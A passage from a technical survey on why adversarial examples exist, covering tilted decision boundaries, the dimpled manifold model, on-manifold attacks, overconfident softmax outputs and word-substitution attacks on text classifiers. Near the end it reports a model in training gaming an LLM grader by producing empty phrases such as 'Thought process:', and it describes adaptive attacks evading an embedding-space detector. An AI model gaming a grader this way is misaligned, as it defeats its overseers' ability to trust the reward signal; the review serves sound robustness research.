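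The formula comes from stretching the $z$ axis until the cloud of data is round. In a round cloud, two boundaries through the centre that differ by an angle $\alpha$ give different labels to the points in two opposite wedges, which together contain a fraction $\alpha/\pi$ of the data. The arctangents are the angles of the two boundaries after stretching.

In Tanay and Griffin's example, $v_y = 1$, $v_z = 10^{-6}$, and the tilt goes from 10% to 90% of a right angle, or from 9° to 81°. Only 0.2% of the labels change. Meanwhile the typical distance to the boundary is multiplied by

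$$\frac{\cos 81^\circ}{\cos 9^\circ} = \frac{0.156}{0.988} \approx 0.158,$$

so it falls by about 84%.

The tilt also changes the direction of the shortest path to the boundary. For an input at $y = 1$, $z = 0$, that path goes 0.98 along $y$ and 0.15 along $z$ before the tilt, and 0.02 along $y$ and 0.15 along $z$ after it. The attacker no longer has to alter the feature that separates the classes. Natural inputs have a standard deviation of 0.001 along $z$, so a step of 0.15 is about 150 standard deviations. The altered input is close to the original but far outside the data, as in the off-manifold conjecture.

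Tilting the boundary changes few labels only while the variance along $z$ is low enough. With the same variances, reducing the distance a hundredfold would require a tilt of about 89.4° and would change about 3% of the labels.

### Overfitting as a cause of tilt

The derivation doesn't explain why training would produce a tilted boundary rather than an upright one. Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting, in which a classifier fits accidents of its training data. They trained linear classifiers to separate 3s from 7s with seven levels of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. They measured tilt as the angle between a classifier's weight vector and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7.

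The angle was about 4° with the strongest regularisation and reached about 83° with weak regularisation. Test error was lowest between these extremes. As regularisation weakened past that point, the classifiers made almost no training errors but more test errors, and their weights shifted towards directions in which the digits varied little. The weights never shifted towards directions in which the digits did not vary, because tilting that way cannot correct any training error. Overfitting therefore explains tilting only along directions in which the digits vary at least slightly.

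The tilt became extreme when Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits to have equal variance in every direction. The classifier got only 1.5% of test digits wrong, yet changes of around $10^{-18}$ in pixel distance could alter its labels. Tanay and Griffin suspected that deep networks have a curved version of the same problem, but they tested only linear classifiers.

### Dimples in a curved boundary

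*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes a version of this explanation for deep networks. In a three-dimensional illustration, natural images are points on a horizontal sheet, with cats and bowls of guacamole in scattered patches. According to the model, training first lays the boundary almost flat along the sheet, rather than building a vertical wall that winds between the patches. It then pushes the boundary slightly below the cats and slightly above the guacamole. Shamir and colleagues call these phases clinging and dimpling.

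The proposed explanation is that training corrects mistakes by pushing the boundary past misclassified examples. These corrections pull the boundary down where it starts above the sheet of data and up where it starts below. Shallow dimples in the boundary are then enough to label each patch of the sheet if the network's score changes steeply in the vertical direction. That steepness also lets an attacker change the label with a tiny vertical step. Such a step doesn't make a picture of a cat look more like guacamole, which would explain why adversarial changes to the picture look like noise.

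Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks trained on data lying on a line in a plane and on a plane in three-dimensional space. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance fell quickly at the start of training and then stopped falling, which fits the model, although it was already small before training began.

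They used autoencoders, networks that compress an image into $k$ numbers and rebuild it, to estimate directions on the manifold of real images. They then measured one ratio comparing the length of an adversarial change with the length of its on-manifold part, and another comparing how far an attack must go when confined to the manifold with how far it must go without that constraint.

| Images | Pixel values, $n$ | Manifold dimension, $k$ | Whole change ÷ on-manifold part | Confined distance ÷ free distance | $\sqrt{n/k}$ |
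|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 784 | 16 | 3.68 | 3.64 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 5.59 | 6.23 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.50 | 5.70 | 6.5 |

Attacks restricted to off-manifold directions had to move the input only 1% to 3% farther than unrestricted attacks. The on-manifold part of an ordinary adversarial change accounted for just 8%, 4% and 2% of the change's effect on the network's scores.

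### How much the measurements support the model

The last column of the table gives the ratio expected for a change in a random direction. By that standard, adversarial changes were less perpendicular to the manifold than random ones for MNIST and ImageNet, and only slightly more perpendicular for CIFAR-10. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that most directions are nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional surface. They suggest that MNIST is an exception because a linear classifier can handle it.

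The same baseline applies to the distances. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) confined attacks on image classifiers to random sets of directions. An attack with $k$ directions had to move about $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as far to succeed as often as one with all $n$. Most of the extra distance needed on the manifold is therefore what an attack would need in any equally small set of directions.

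The three measurements also overlap so much that they amount to one piece of evidence. If the network's scores are roughly linear over such short distances, the two ratios in the table should be equal, and they nearly are. The on-manifold share of the effect should then be one divided by the square of that ratio, which gives 7%, 3% and 3%, close to the reported figures.

That evidence still supports part of the off-manifold conjecture. A classifier that responded only to changes along the manifold would have a ratio of 1, and these networks' ratios are far from 1. But the results give little sign that training makes networks especially steep in perpendicular directions, as the dimpled manifold model requires. The fitted manifold is also crude. On CIFAR-10, the rebuilt images were on average 7.88 from the originals, while the adversarial images were only about 0.30 away.

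Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning papers on YouTube, disputed the dimpled manifold model soon after it appeared. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Let's Play Index's page about his video, lists an alternative "Stretchy Feature Model" and his replication code.

A different challenge comes from a 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They altered images to fool one network, labelled each image with that network's wrong answer, and trained a second network on the results. The second network still classified many ordinary images correctly. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial changes contain real but fragile features that predict the class. Shamir and colleagues answer that the altered images form a shifted sheet, and that a network fitting the wrong labels on this sheet roughly recreates the first network's boundary. Both accounts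 fit the result, and *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes the cause of adversarial examples as an open problem.

### Directions that training leaves alone

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that off-manifold sensitivity can arise without overfitting. They studied a network with one trained layer and data confined to a linear subspace. Each training step changes a neuron's weights by a combination of the training inputs, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the data keeps its random initial values. Because of these values, a small change to the input perpendicular to the data can flip the label. This could explain why the ratios in the table are close to random. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights reduced this sensitivity.

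Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that the effect disappears if training continues to convergence, because the trained part of the weights outgrows the random part. In their model, each cluster of data also has a small random offset and some noise in the extra dimensions. Training then gives weight to those dimensions, and they prove that the classifier becomes easier to fool as the number of extra dimensions grows. This resembles tilting, since the classifier uses small variations that carry little of the real signal. Their conclusion that needlessly high resolution increases vulnerability conflicts with Tanay and Griffin's result on enlarged digits, though the two studies used different classifiers.

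If tilt causes adversarial examples, adversarial training should reduce it. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, observed this in a two-dimensional example. On three image datasets, they also found that adversarial examples lay closer to a fitted manifold after the network had been adversarially trained. Shamir and colleagues would expect a similar result because adversarial training deepens the dimples, so crossing the boundary perpendicular to the manifold takes a longer step and moving along the manifold becomes relatively easier.

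### What an attacker can reach with words

Text classifiers meet the first condition for tilting. Zheng and colleagues' defence needed only five to ten of the 768 directions in BERT's vector, which leaves hundreds along which the boundary could tilt with little loss of accuracy. Removing the minor directions restored many correct labels, as we would expect if the boundary were tilted. A more direct test would compare the final layer's weights with the line joining the average embeddings of the two classes, as Tanay and Griffin did for digits.

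However, an attacker on text cannot choose an embedding freely. In the two-dimensional example, the attacker had to move about 150 standard deviations along $z$. Suppose the attacker can only change three words of a twenty-word review, which gives $1.4 \times 10^8$ possible versions. If their embeddings were normally distributed along $z$, with the same small spread as those of natural reviews, the most extreme version would be only about six standard deviations out, so none would cross the boundary even though it is close by.

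A tilted boundary can therefore explain attacks on text only if the language model also gives some ordinary-looking strings very unusual embeddings. Nguyen and Luu's distance measurements suggest that it does. Part of the weakness may then lie in how the model computes embeddings, and correcting the tilt of the final boundary would not fix that part.

The same limit applies at the input, where an attacker who can only submit text cannot directly use a network's sensitivity to embedding changes that no token in the vocabulary can produce. The proof by Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi would suggest that a network may be very sensitive to such changes. Defences that train on altered embeddings may therefore spend effort on changes this attacker cannot make. ASCC trains on mixtures of synonym embeddings and, to avoid this, adds a term that pushes each mixture towards a real word.

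The linear explanation applies to text in a coarser form. An attacker cannot make thousands of invisible changes to a review, but the small drops in the correct label's score from individual word swaps can add up, as they do in TextFooler. Pockets may describe some adversarial text better than they describe adversarial images, since replacing or removing a single token broke most of the gibberish prompts that Cherepanova and Zou found.

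## Letter images with a known manifold, and two spheres

Nguyen and Luu's distances for text are only as reliable as the surface they fitted. Two image experiments from 2018 avoid this problem because the researchers generated the data and so knew the manifold exactly. No text experiments and few image experiments have this advantage. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, built new image collections with known geometry because they found existing data either too simple or too hard to measure.

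### Letters in a thousand fonts

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, took the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts. For each letter in each font, they made 112 images, 28 pixels on a side, by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letter by random amounts within fixed ranges. Six numbers determine the transformation, so the images of one letter in one font form a six-dimensional manifold in the 784-dimensional space of pixel values. A decoder turns these six numbers, $z$, into an image, $\text{dec}(z)$.

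Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 of these images and attacked 1,000 test images. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and stopped as soon as the label changed. To find how far an attacked image $\tilde x$ was from the manifold, they searched for the closest image the decoder could produce:

$$\pi(\tilde x) = \text{dec}(\tilde z), \qquad \tilde z = \arg\min_{z} \lVert \text{dec}(z) - \tilde x \rVert.$$

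The search kept the original letter and font and varied only the transformation. It nearly always returned the original image, so the change must have been almost at right angles to the manifold. Similarly, if you walk away from a straight road and your starting point is still the nearest point on it, you have walked at right angles to it.

This is good evidence that ordinary adversarial images leave the manifold, because the manifold was known rather than estimated. It is weaker evidence that attacks favour directions off the manifold, because random changes would leave it almost as directly, as with the dimpled manifold measurements. A random direction in 784 dimensions typically makes an angle of about 85 degrees with a six-dimensional manifold.

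Stutz and colleagues also explain why an attack that follows the gradient should leave the manifold. If training has made the classifier's error close to zero everywhere on the manifold around an image, moving along the manifold barely changes the error. The gradient points in the direction of fastest increase, so it must be at right angles to the manifold. This argument fails wherever the classifier makes mistakes on the manifold.

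### Errors on the manifold

To look for such mistakes, Stutz and colleagues first defined what would count. Let $p(y \mid \tilde x)$ be the probability that label $y$ is correct for image $\tilde x$ under the true data distribution. An on-manifold adversarial example for an image with label $y$ is an altered image on the manifold for which

$$f(\tilde x) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad p(y \mid \tilde x) > p(y' \mid \tilde x) \text{ for every other label } y'.$$

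The second condition requires the original label to remain the most probable. The attack by Zhao and colleagues on sentence classifiers had no such condition.

The search then changed the transformation instead of the pixels:

$$\max_{\zeta} \; \ell\big(f(\text{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \zeta \rVert_\infty \leq 0.3,$$

where $\ell$ is the classifier's error and the limit applies to each number in $\zeta$. This produced clean letters at a different angle or size, with none of the noise that ordinary attacks add. Such errors existed, but they were significantly harder to find.

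The decoder always drew the original letter, and Stutz and colleagues took this to preserve the label. But an H turned by 90 degrees looks like an I with serifs, so "I" may be the more probable label. Some of the successes may therefore not meet the definition.

With more training data, the classifiers made fewer errors on test images and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks did not fall. Against simple fully connected networks, ordinary attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time, however accurate the network was. Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalisation, the ability to classify new natural inputs correctly, and that robustness to ordinary attacks is separate from generalisation.

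Training on adversarial examples that lie on the manifold also reduced test error, especially with few training images. The relationship was weaker for photographs of clothing, where Stutz and colleagues had to approximate the manifold with a generator.

### Two spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) used an even simpler manifold. The data were points spread evenly over two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier had to tell which sphere a point was on. A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones.

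Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors without leaving the sphere. After each step that raised the classifier's error, they rescaled the point to its original distance from the centre, so its correct label could not change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors an average of 0.18 away, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In experiments with fewer than 100 dimensions, they found no errors once the classifier had trained for long enough.

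Errors can be both this rare and this close because the sphere is high-dimensional. The squares of a point's $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Nearly all points therefore lie close to the equator, whichever direction is chosen as "up".

Now suppose the classifier is wrong on a share $\mu$ of the sphere. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes have the least room around them, implies that the errors are farthest from the other points on average if they form a single cap around a pole. But the cap has to extend almost to the equator to contain even a small share of the sphere. Its edge is at a height of about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{n}$, where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\mu$. The average distance $d$ to the nearest error is then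 limited to roughly

$$d \lesssim \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The table applies this formula to several error rates.

| Error rate $\mu$ | $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ | Greatest average distance, $n = 500$ | Greatest average distance, $n = 50{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.20 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| $10^{-20}$ | 9.26 | 0.41 | 0.041 |

Even a classifier that errs once in $10^{20}$ points has an error within about 0.41 of the average point. Heights vary by only about 0.045 around the equator, so almost every point is within a few multiples of $1/\sqrt{n}$ of an error. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs and found that their errors were about as far away as the formula allows. On these data, a classifier's errors can be farther away only if it makes fewer of them.

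One of the designs was simple enough to show how the errors arise. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$, where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network is correct everywhere if every $\alpha_i$ is between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. After training on a million points, at least 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was $10^{-11}$ or lower. At a typical point, every coordinate contributes a little to the sum, so coefficients that are too large offset ones that are too small, but a search can find unusual points where they do not.

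More training did not necessarily reduce errors. When Gilmer and colleagues started the same network with perfect coefficients, training lowered the average loss but created errors within 1,000 steps.

### The easiest route to an error

In both experiments, leaving the manifold is the easier way to change a label, by a large margin for the letters and a small one for the spheres. The margin is small for the spheres because a boundary halfway between them is 0.15 from each, while the nearest errors on the inner sphere were about 0.18 away. An attacker who has to stay on the manifold can still find errors in both experiments, and a projection defence such as TMD would not remove them.

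Attacks may leave the manifold mainly because many more directions lead off it than along it. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compared two attacks of equal size on CIFAR-10 photographs, each limited to 500 directions. The attack in the directions in which the photographs varied most cut accuracy to 12%, while the attack in the directions in which they varied least cut it to 22%. The 500 main directions are a crude substitute for the manifold, but the result counts against the idea that individual directions off the manifold are more dangerous than those along it.

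They also attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers through a generator, much as Stutz and colleagues did. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training images | No attack | Ordinary attack | On-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 91.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Ordinary adversarial | 80.7 | 50.2 | 8.5 |
| On-manifold adversarial | 78.9 | 3.2 | 26.7 |
| Both adversarial kinds | 79.2 | 49.8 | 28.5 |

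Training against ordinary attacks gave little protection against on-manifold attacks, and vice versa, which supports the view that the two kinds of attack exploit different weaknesses. But the generator could change the pixels more than the ordinary attack could, so the last two columns do not show which attack is stronger for the same amount of pixel change.

On-manifold training also lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by about 13 points, whereas Stutz and colleagues had found that it helped on letters. But it raised accuracy on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, from 74.7% to 78.1%. The benefit probably depends on how well the generator matches the real images.

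Removing the extra directions by reducing the dimension of the data has not made image classifiers robust in practice either, as Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*.

### Does generalisation error explain these cases?

Stutz and colleagues call on-manifold adversarial examples "merely generalization errors". This is partly true by definition, since test error counts misclassified natural inputs. But calling them that does not explain why a search finds such an input near almost every starting point when random sampling finds so few.

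For the spheres, the error rate and the number of dimensions explain why errors are nearby, because together they limit how far away the errors can be, whatever the classifier's design. The letter experiments show that on-manifold attacks succeed less often as test error falls, but they don't explain why the remaining errors lie where they do.

The error rate limits the distance to errors much less for real images than for points on a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of handwritten digits but was an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. The hypothetical errors could be far away because digits, unlike points on a sphere, vary much more in some directions than in others. When they instead placed the errors along a direction in which digits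 hardly vary, as a tilted decision boundary would, the set contained only about 0.01% of digits but was an average distance of just 0.084 away.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, reached a similar conclusion for CIFAR-10. They found a region containing about 5% of the images. An attacker who could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range could get only 6.3% of the images into that region, including those already there. A classifier that erred only in this region would be 93.7% accurate under attack. The method used in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) had put the reachable share at 18.1%. The classifier trained on ordinary adversarial images in the table above was only 50.2% accurate under an attack of the same size, though it also made more errors on unaltered images.

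Nobody knows how to train the hypothetical classifier, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that such estimates also need to take the labels into account. Still, the shape of the data does not force ordinary image errors to be as close as they are. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) makes the distinction precise for a simpler case. For attacks that preserve the correct label, the error rate under attack starts at the ordinary error rate when the permitted change is close to zero, and approaches 100% as the change grows. How quickly it rises depends on where the errors are.

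### From spheres to strings of words

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to many other spaces, including strings of $n$ independently chosen symbols, where distance is the number of symbols that differ, as in a word-substitution attack. They proved that an attacker needs to change only on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ symbols to turn a typical string into one that the classifier gets wrong.

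A standard inequality supplies the constant. The average number of changes needed is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\ln\frac{1}{\mu}}.$$

At BERT's error rate of 7.85%, the limit for an IMDB review of average length would be about 20 words, fewer than the 31 that Nguyen and Luu allowed.

This does not prove that attacks on reviews must succeed, because the words in a review are far from independent. The theorem also allows the meaning to change, and 20 unrestricted changes can easily turn praise into complaint. Nothing here keeps the correct label fixed the way rescaling did on the spheres, so an altered review counts as an error if the classifier's label is wrong for the *new* text.

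### Clean and attacked images in a shared embedding space

When the manifold is unknown, researchers can still measure how far an input lies from a sample of clean data. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) applies this idea to models that embed images and text together, such as CLIP. Its detector compares an image's embedding with those of a random batch of unaltered images. One version uses the average distance to the ten nearest embeddings, and another uses local intrinsic dimension.

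The table gives results on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. AUC is the probability, in per cent, that the detector scores a random attacked image higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give 50. Each cell gives the result for a standard attack, then for an adaptive attack that is also designed to lower the detector's score. The models ALBEF and TCL combine the image and text embeddings into a joint embedding.

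| Model | Embedding attacked | Nearest neighbours | Local intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, convolutional | Image | 99.99 / 67.82 | 98.45 / 83.81 |
| CLIP, transformer | Image | 100 / 61.16 | 99.37 / 31.56 |
| ALBEF | Image | 99.75 / 51.38 | 94.99 / 71.78 |
| ALBEF | Joint | 54.84 / 49.82 | 74.26 / 89.83 |
| TCL | Image | 96.10 / 51.27 | 90.88 / 77.15 |
| TCL | Joint | 32.89 / 50.57 | 84.72 / 91.83 |

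Standard attacks on the image embedding clearly move it away from clean embeddings. In a separate test with CLIP, attacked embeddings also had more of their length in directions that clean embeddings rarely use. Both results support the off-manifold conjecture for these attacks. But when the attack targeted TCL's joint embedding, the nearest-neighbour score was 32.89, which means attacked images were usually closer to the clean sample than clean images were. An attack can therefore succeed without moving the image embedding away from clean data.

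The theory behind GeoDetect assumes much of what the conjecture would need to establish. It assumes that the reference data contain no attacks, that embeddings follow normal distributions and that every clean embedding lies within a distance $\alpha$ of a manifold. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues then derive a larger distance, $\gamma$, for attacked embeddings. This derivation assumes that the attacker makes them as unlike clean ones as possible, but a real attacker only needs to cause a wrong output.

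They conclude that if $\gamma > 3\alpha$, an attacked embedding is on average farther from a random clean embedding than another clean embedding is. Distance from the manifold alone does not guarantee this. Suppose clean embeddings are spread evenly along a line 100 units long. A point one unit above the middle is on average about 25 units from a clean embedding, while a clean point at one end is on average 50 units away.

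Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe the detector as robust to adaptive attacks, but the nearest-neighbour version falls close to chance on ALBEF and TCL. The version based on local intrinsic dimension does better, except on the transformer version of CLIP. These scores do not measure how many of the adaptive images still fooled the model. If most did, standard attacks leave the region of clean embeddings only as a side effect, and an attack can succeed without leaving it. The results are also limited evidence about text, because the attacks that altered captions could change only one token.

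## Confident labels for inputs that belong to no class

The classifier's last step divides all of the probability among its labels, so it has to choose one even for an input that belongs to no class. An attacker would gain little by leaving the data manifold if the classifier could decline to answer.

### Scores that must add up to one

The softmax function turns the network's scores $f_k(x)$ for its $K$ labels into probabilities:

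$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}.$$

Softmax turns a classifier's scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The probabilities always sum to one, so with two labels the more likely one gets at least 50%, whatever the input. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Scores of 7 and 0 give a confidence of 99.9%, and so do scores of −50 and −57. Confidence can therefore be high even when every score is low because no label fits.

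Confidence measures how likely a label is relative to the other known labels. It does not measure density, which is how probable inputs near $x$ are.

Suppose each input is a single number $x$ from one of two equally common classes. Both classes are normally distributed with variance 1, the negative class around −1 and the positive class around +1. The exact probability that $x$ belongs to the positive class is $1/(1+e^{-2x})$.

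| $x$ | Confidence in the positive class | Density under the positive class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.05 |
| 10 | $1 - 2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $10^{-18}$ |

The classifier's confidence is far higher at 10, where data almost never occur, than at 1, the most typical positive input. This happens even when training has worked correctly, because if every input comes from one of the two classes, an input at 10 almost certainly comes from the positive one.

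The classifier's near-certainty is correct only if every input comes from one of its classes. Suppose instead that one input in a million is a stray from outside them, equally likely to fall anywhere between −100 and 100. At $x = 10$, strays contribute a density of $5 \times 10^{-9}$ and the positive class about $5 \times 10^{-19}$, so an input there is ten billion times more likely to be a stray than a member of the positive class.

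In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used this distinction to explain why a photograph classifier labelled their evolved images with more than 99% confidence, even though people could not recognise them. They suggested that a model of the full density $p(x)$ could discount such labels, but the generative models of the time could not handle photographs well enough to test this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) extends the criticism to detectors that rely on a classifier's scores or internal features. An out-of-distribution input can produce typical features, and such a detector will then miss it.

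### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that many neural networks behave like the bell-curve classifier. A ReLU network replaces negative numbers with zero between its layers. This divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input.

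Now start from an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so the path cannot return to a region it has left, and there are finitely many of them. From some point on, the path stays in one region, where the scores are

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k.$$

As $\alpha$ grows, the label with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ eventually has the highest score, and its lead over every other label grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so its confidence approaches 100%. This holds for almost every direction if no two labels have the same $v_k$ in that region.

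Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only delays the effect. A classifier that follows Chow's rule, rejecting inputs when its confidence is low, would still accept these inputs.

High confidence far from the training data is a separate fault from having to pick a label for every input. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose scores approach zero far from the training examples. Such a network still has to pick a label for a distant input, but its confidence approaches $1/K$ for $K$ classes, the lowest possible value, so a confidence threshold would reject the input.

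### Why the theorem does not transfer to text

The theorem requires an input that can grow without limit, but text can't be scaled up this way. Each position in a text holds one of a fixed set of token embeddings, so a model with a maximum length has a finite number of possible inputs. Images are also limited, because pixel values have a maximum. When Hein and colleagues scaled up random images until a network was 99.9% confident, most of the results were no longer valid images.

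Language models also apply layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales an internal vector so that its numbers have mean zero and variance one. This cancels any overall growth in the vector. A normalised vector of 768 numbers has length $\sqrt{768}$, or about 27.7. If a linear layer computes the label scores from this vector, the gap between the scores of two labels with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ is at most $27.7\,\lVert w_1 - w_2 \rVert$ plus a constant.

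Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a more general result for infinitely wide networks. A single normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps the average output bounded, however far the input is from the training data. Without one, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs.

But a bounded score can still produce high confidence. A gap of 7 is enough for 99.9% confidence, and the limit above allows that gap once $\lVert w_1 - w_2 \rVert$ exceeds about 0.25. The proof that confidence must be high no longer applies after normalisation, but normalisation gives no reason to expect low confidence.

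Some evidence suggests that confidence is often lower on unusual inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues found that predictions usually drift towards a cautious constant as inputs become more unusual. For a classifier, this constant is the share of each label in the training data. In the image networks they examined, unusual inputs matched the directions in the later layers' weights less well, so the signal weakened and the network's fixed terms dominated the output. They observed the drift across eight datasets, including Amazon reviews classified by a smaller version of BERT.

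Adversarial inputs were an exception. Results from Hein and colleagues fit this pattern. Their digit classifier had an average confidence of 99% on digits and 46% on noise images, but searching near each noise image for a higher-confidence input raised the average to 100%. For images, then, such a search seems to affect confidence more than distance from the data does.

### Word salad and one-word questions

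Text classifiers can be confident about nonsense even when no one has searched for inputs that fool them. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) scrambled sentences in several ways, such as sorting the words alphabetically, shuffling them or dropping half of them. Crowd workers judged most of the results incomprehensible. RoBERTa's average confidence on film-review sentences was 99.8% before scrambling and 99.1% after. On pairs of sentences, where the model decides whether the second follows from the first, it was 98.3% before and 94.6% after.

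The model becomes only slightly more cautious here, perhaps because scrambled text is less unusual to it than to a reader. A shuffled review contains the same words as the original, and those words provide much of the evidence for its label. When Gupta and colleagues trained a model only on shuffled film-review sentences, it labelled 92% of normal sentences correctly, against about 94% for a model trained on normal sentences. They argue that scrambled text has no correct label. This is convincing for sentence pairs, where meaning depends on who did what to whom, but less so for a sorted review that still contains "dull" and "tedious".

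Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) removed words more selectively in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. Their method, input reduction, ranks words by importance much as TextFooler does, but it deletes one of the least important words and repeats this as long as the model's answer stays the same. A beam search tries several deletion orders at once to find the shortest version that keeps the answer.

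The method reduced one question about a paragraph on Nikola Tesla, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", to the single word "did". The model still gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%. On average, the method left about two words of each question, and between one and two words of each second sentence in the sentence-pair task.

People could no longer do the tasks well. The table shows their percentage accuracy on examples the model had answered correctly. For questions about paragraphs, the figure measures how much the answers overlap.

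| Task | Original | Reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Question about a paragraph | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Question about a picture | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| Sentence pair, second follows from first | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| Sentence pair, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| Sentence pair, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 |

Forced choice guarantees that the model will give some answer to the question "did", but it does not explain 91% confidence. The model may have been confident partly because it still had the whole paragraph, and a paragraph often suggests what someone would ask about it. Associations in the training data probably also contribute. When Feng and colleagues gave reduced sentence pairs to a model with a different design, it made the same prediction as the first model 81.3% of the time. Two different models are unlikely to share so many accidental errors, so both had probably learned that certain words go with certain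 labels.

These inputs also complicate the idea of distance from natural text, because an input can be one word away from a natural question and still have no correct answer. "Did" is nothing like a normal question, but a question often becomes unanswerable long before it is cut down that far. Deleting the team name from "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" makes it unanswerable, since the paragraph covers both teams, yet the model's confidence barely changes.

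### Graders that accept empty answers

Language models now often act as graders that read a question, a reference answer and a response, then output yes or no. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that many graders accepted responses with no content, such as a colon or the words "Thought process:". On questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted ten such responses an average of 66% of the time, GPT-4o 10%, and o1 and Claude 4 less than 1%.

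The fault became apparent when a model in training began to produce almost nothing but these phrases, because the grader kept rewarding them. Training had in effect become a search for the grader's errors. The grader did have a correct option, since a colon should be graded "no", so forced choice does not explain the fault.

### The set of images a network accepts

How much of the input space does a classifier label with confidence? Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured this for images. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all images to which it assigns that class with high confidence:

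$$\text{PM}_c = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\},$$

where $D$ is the number of pixel values, 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

To sample from this set, they start with an image of uniform random noise and change its pixels in the direction that most increases the log-probability of the class. After each step, they bring any pixel outside the allowed range back into it. They stop when the confidence exceeds 0.9.

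They summarise the spread of the samples with the participation ratio. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction, the ratio is

$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

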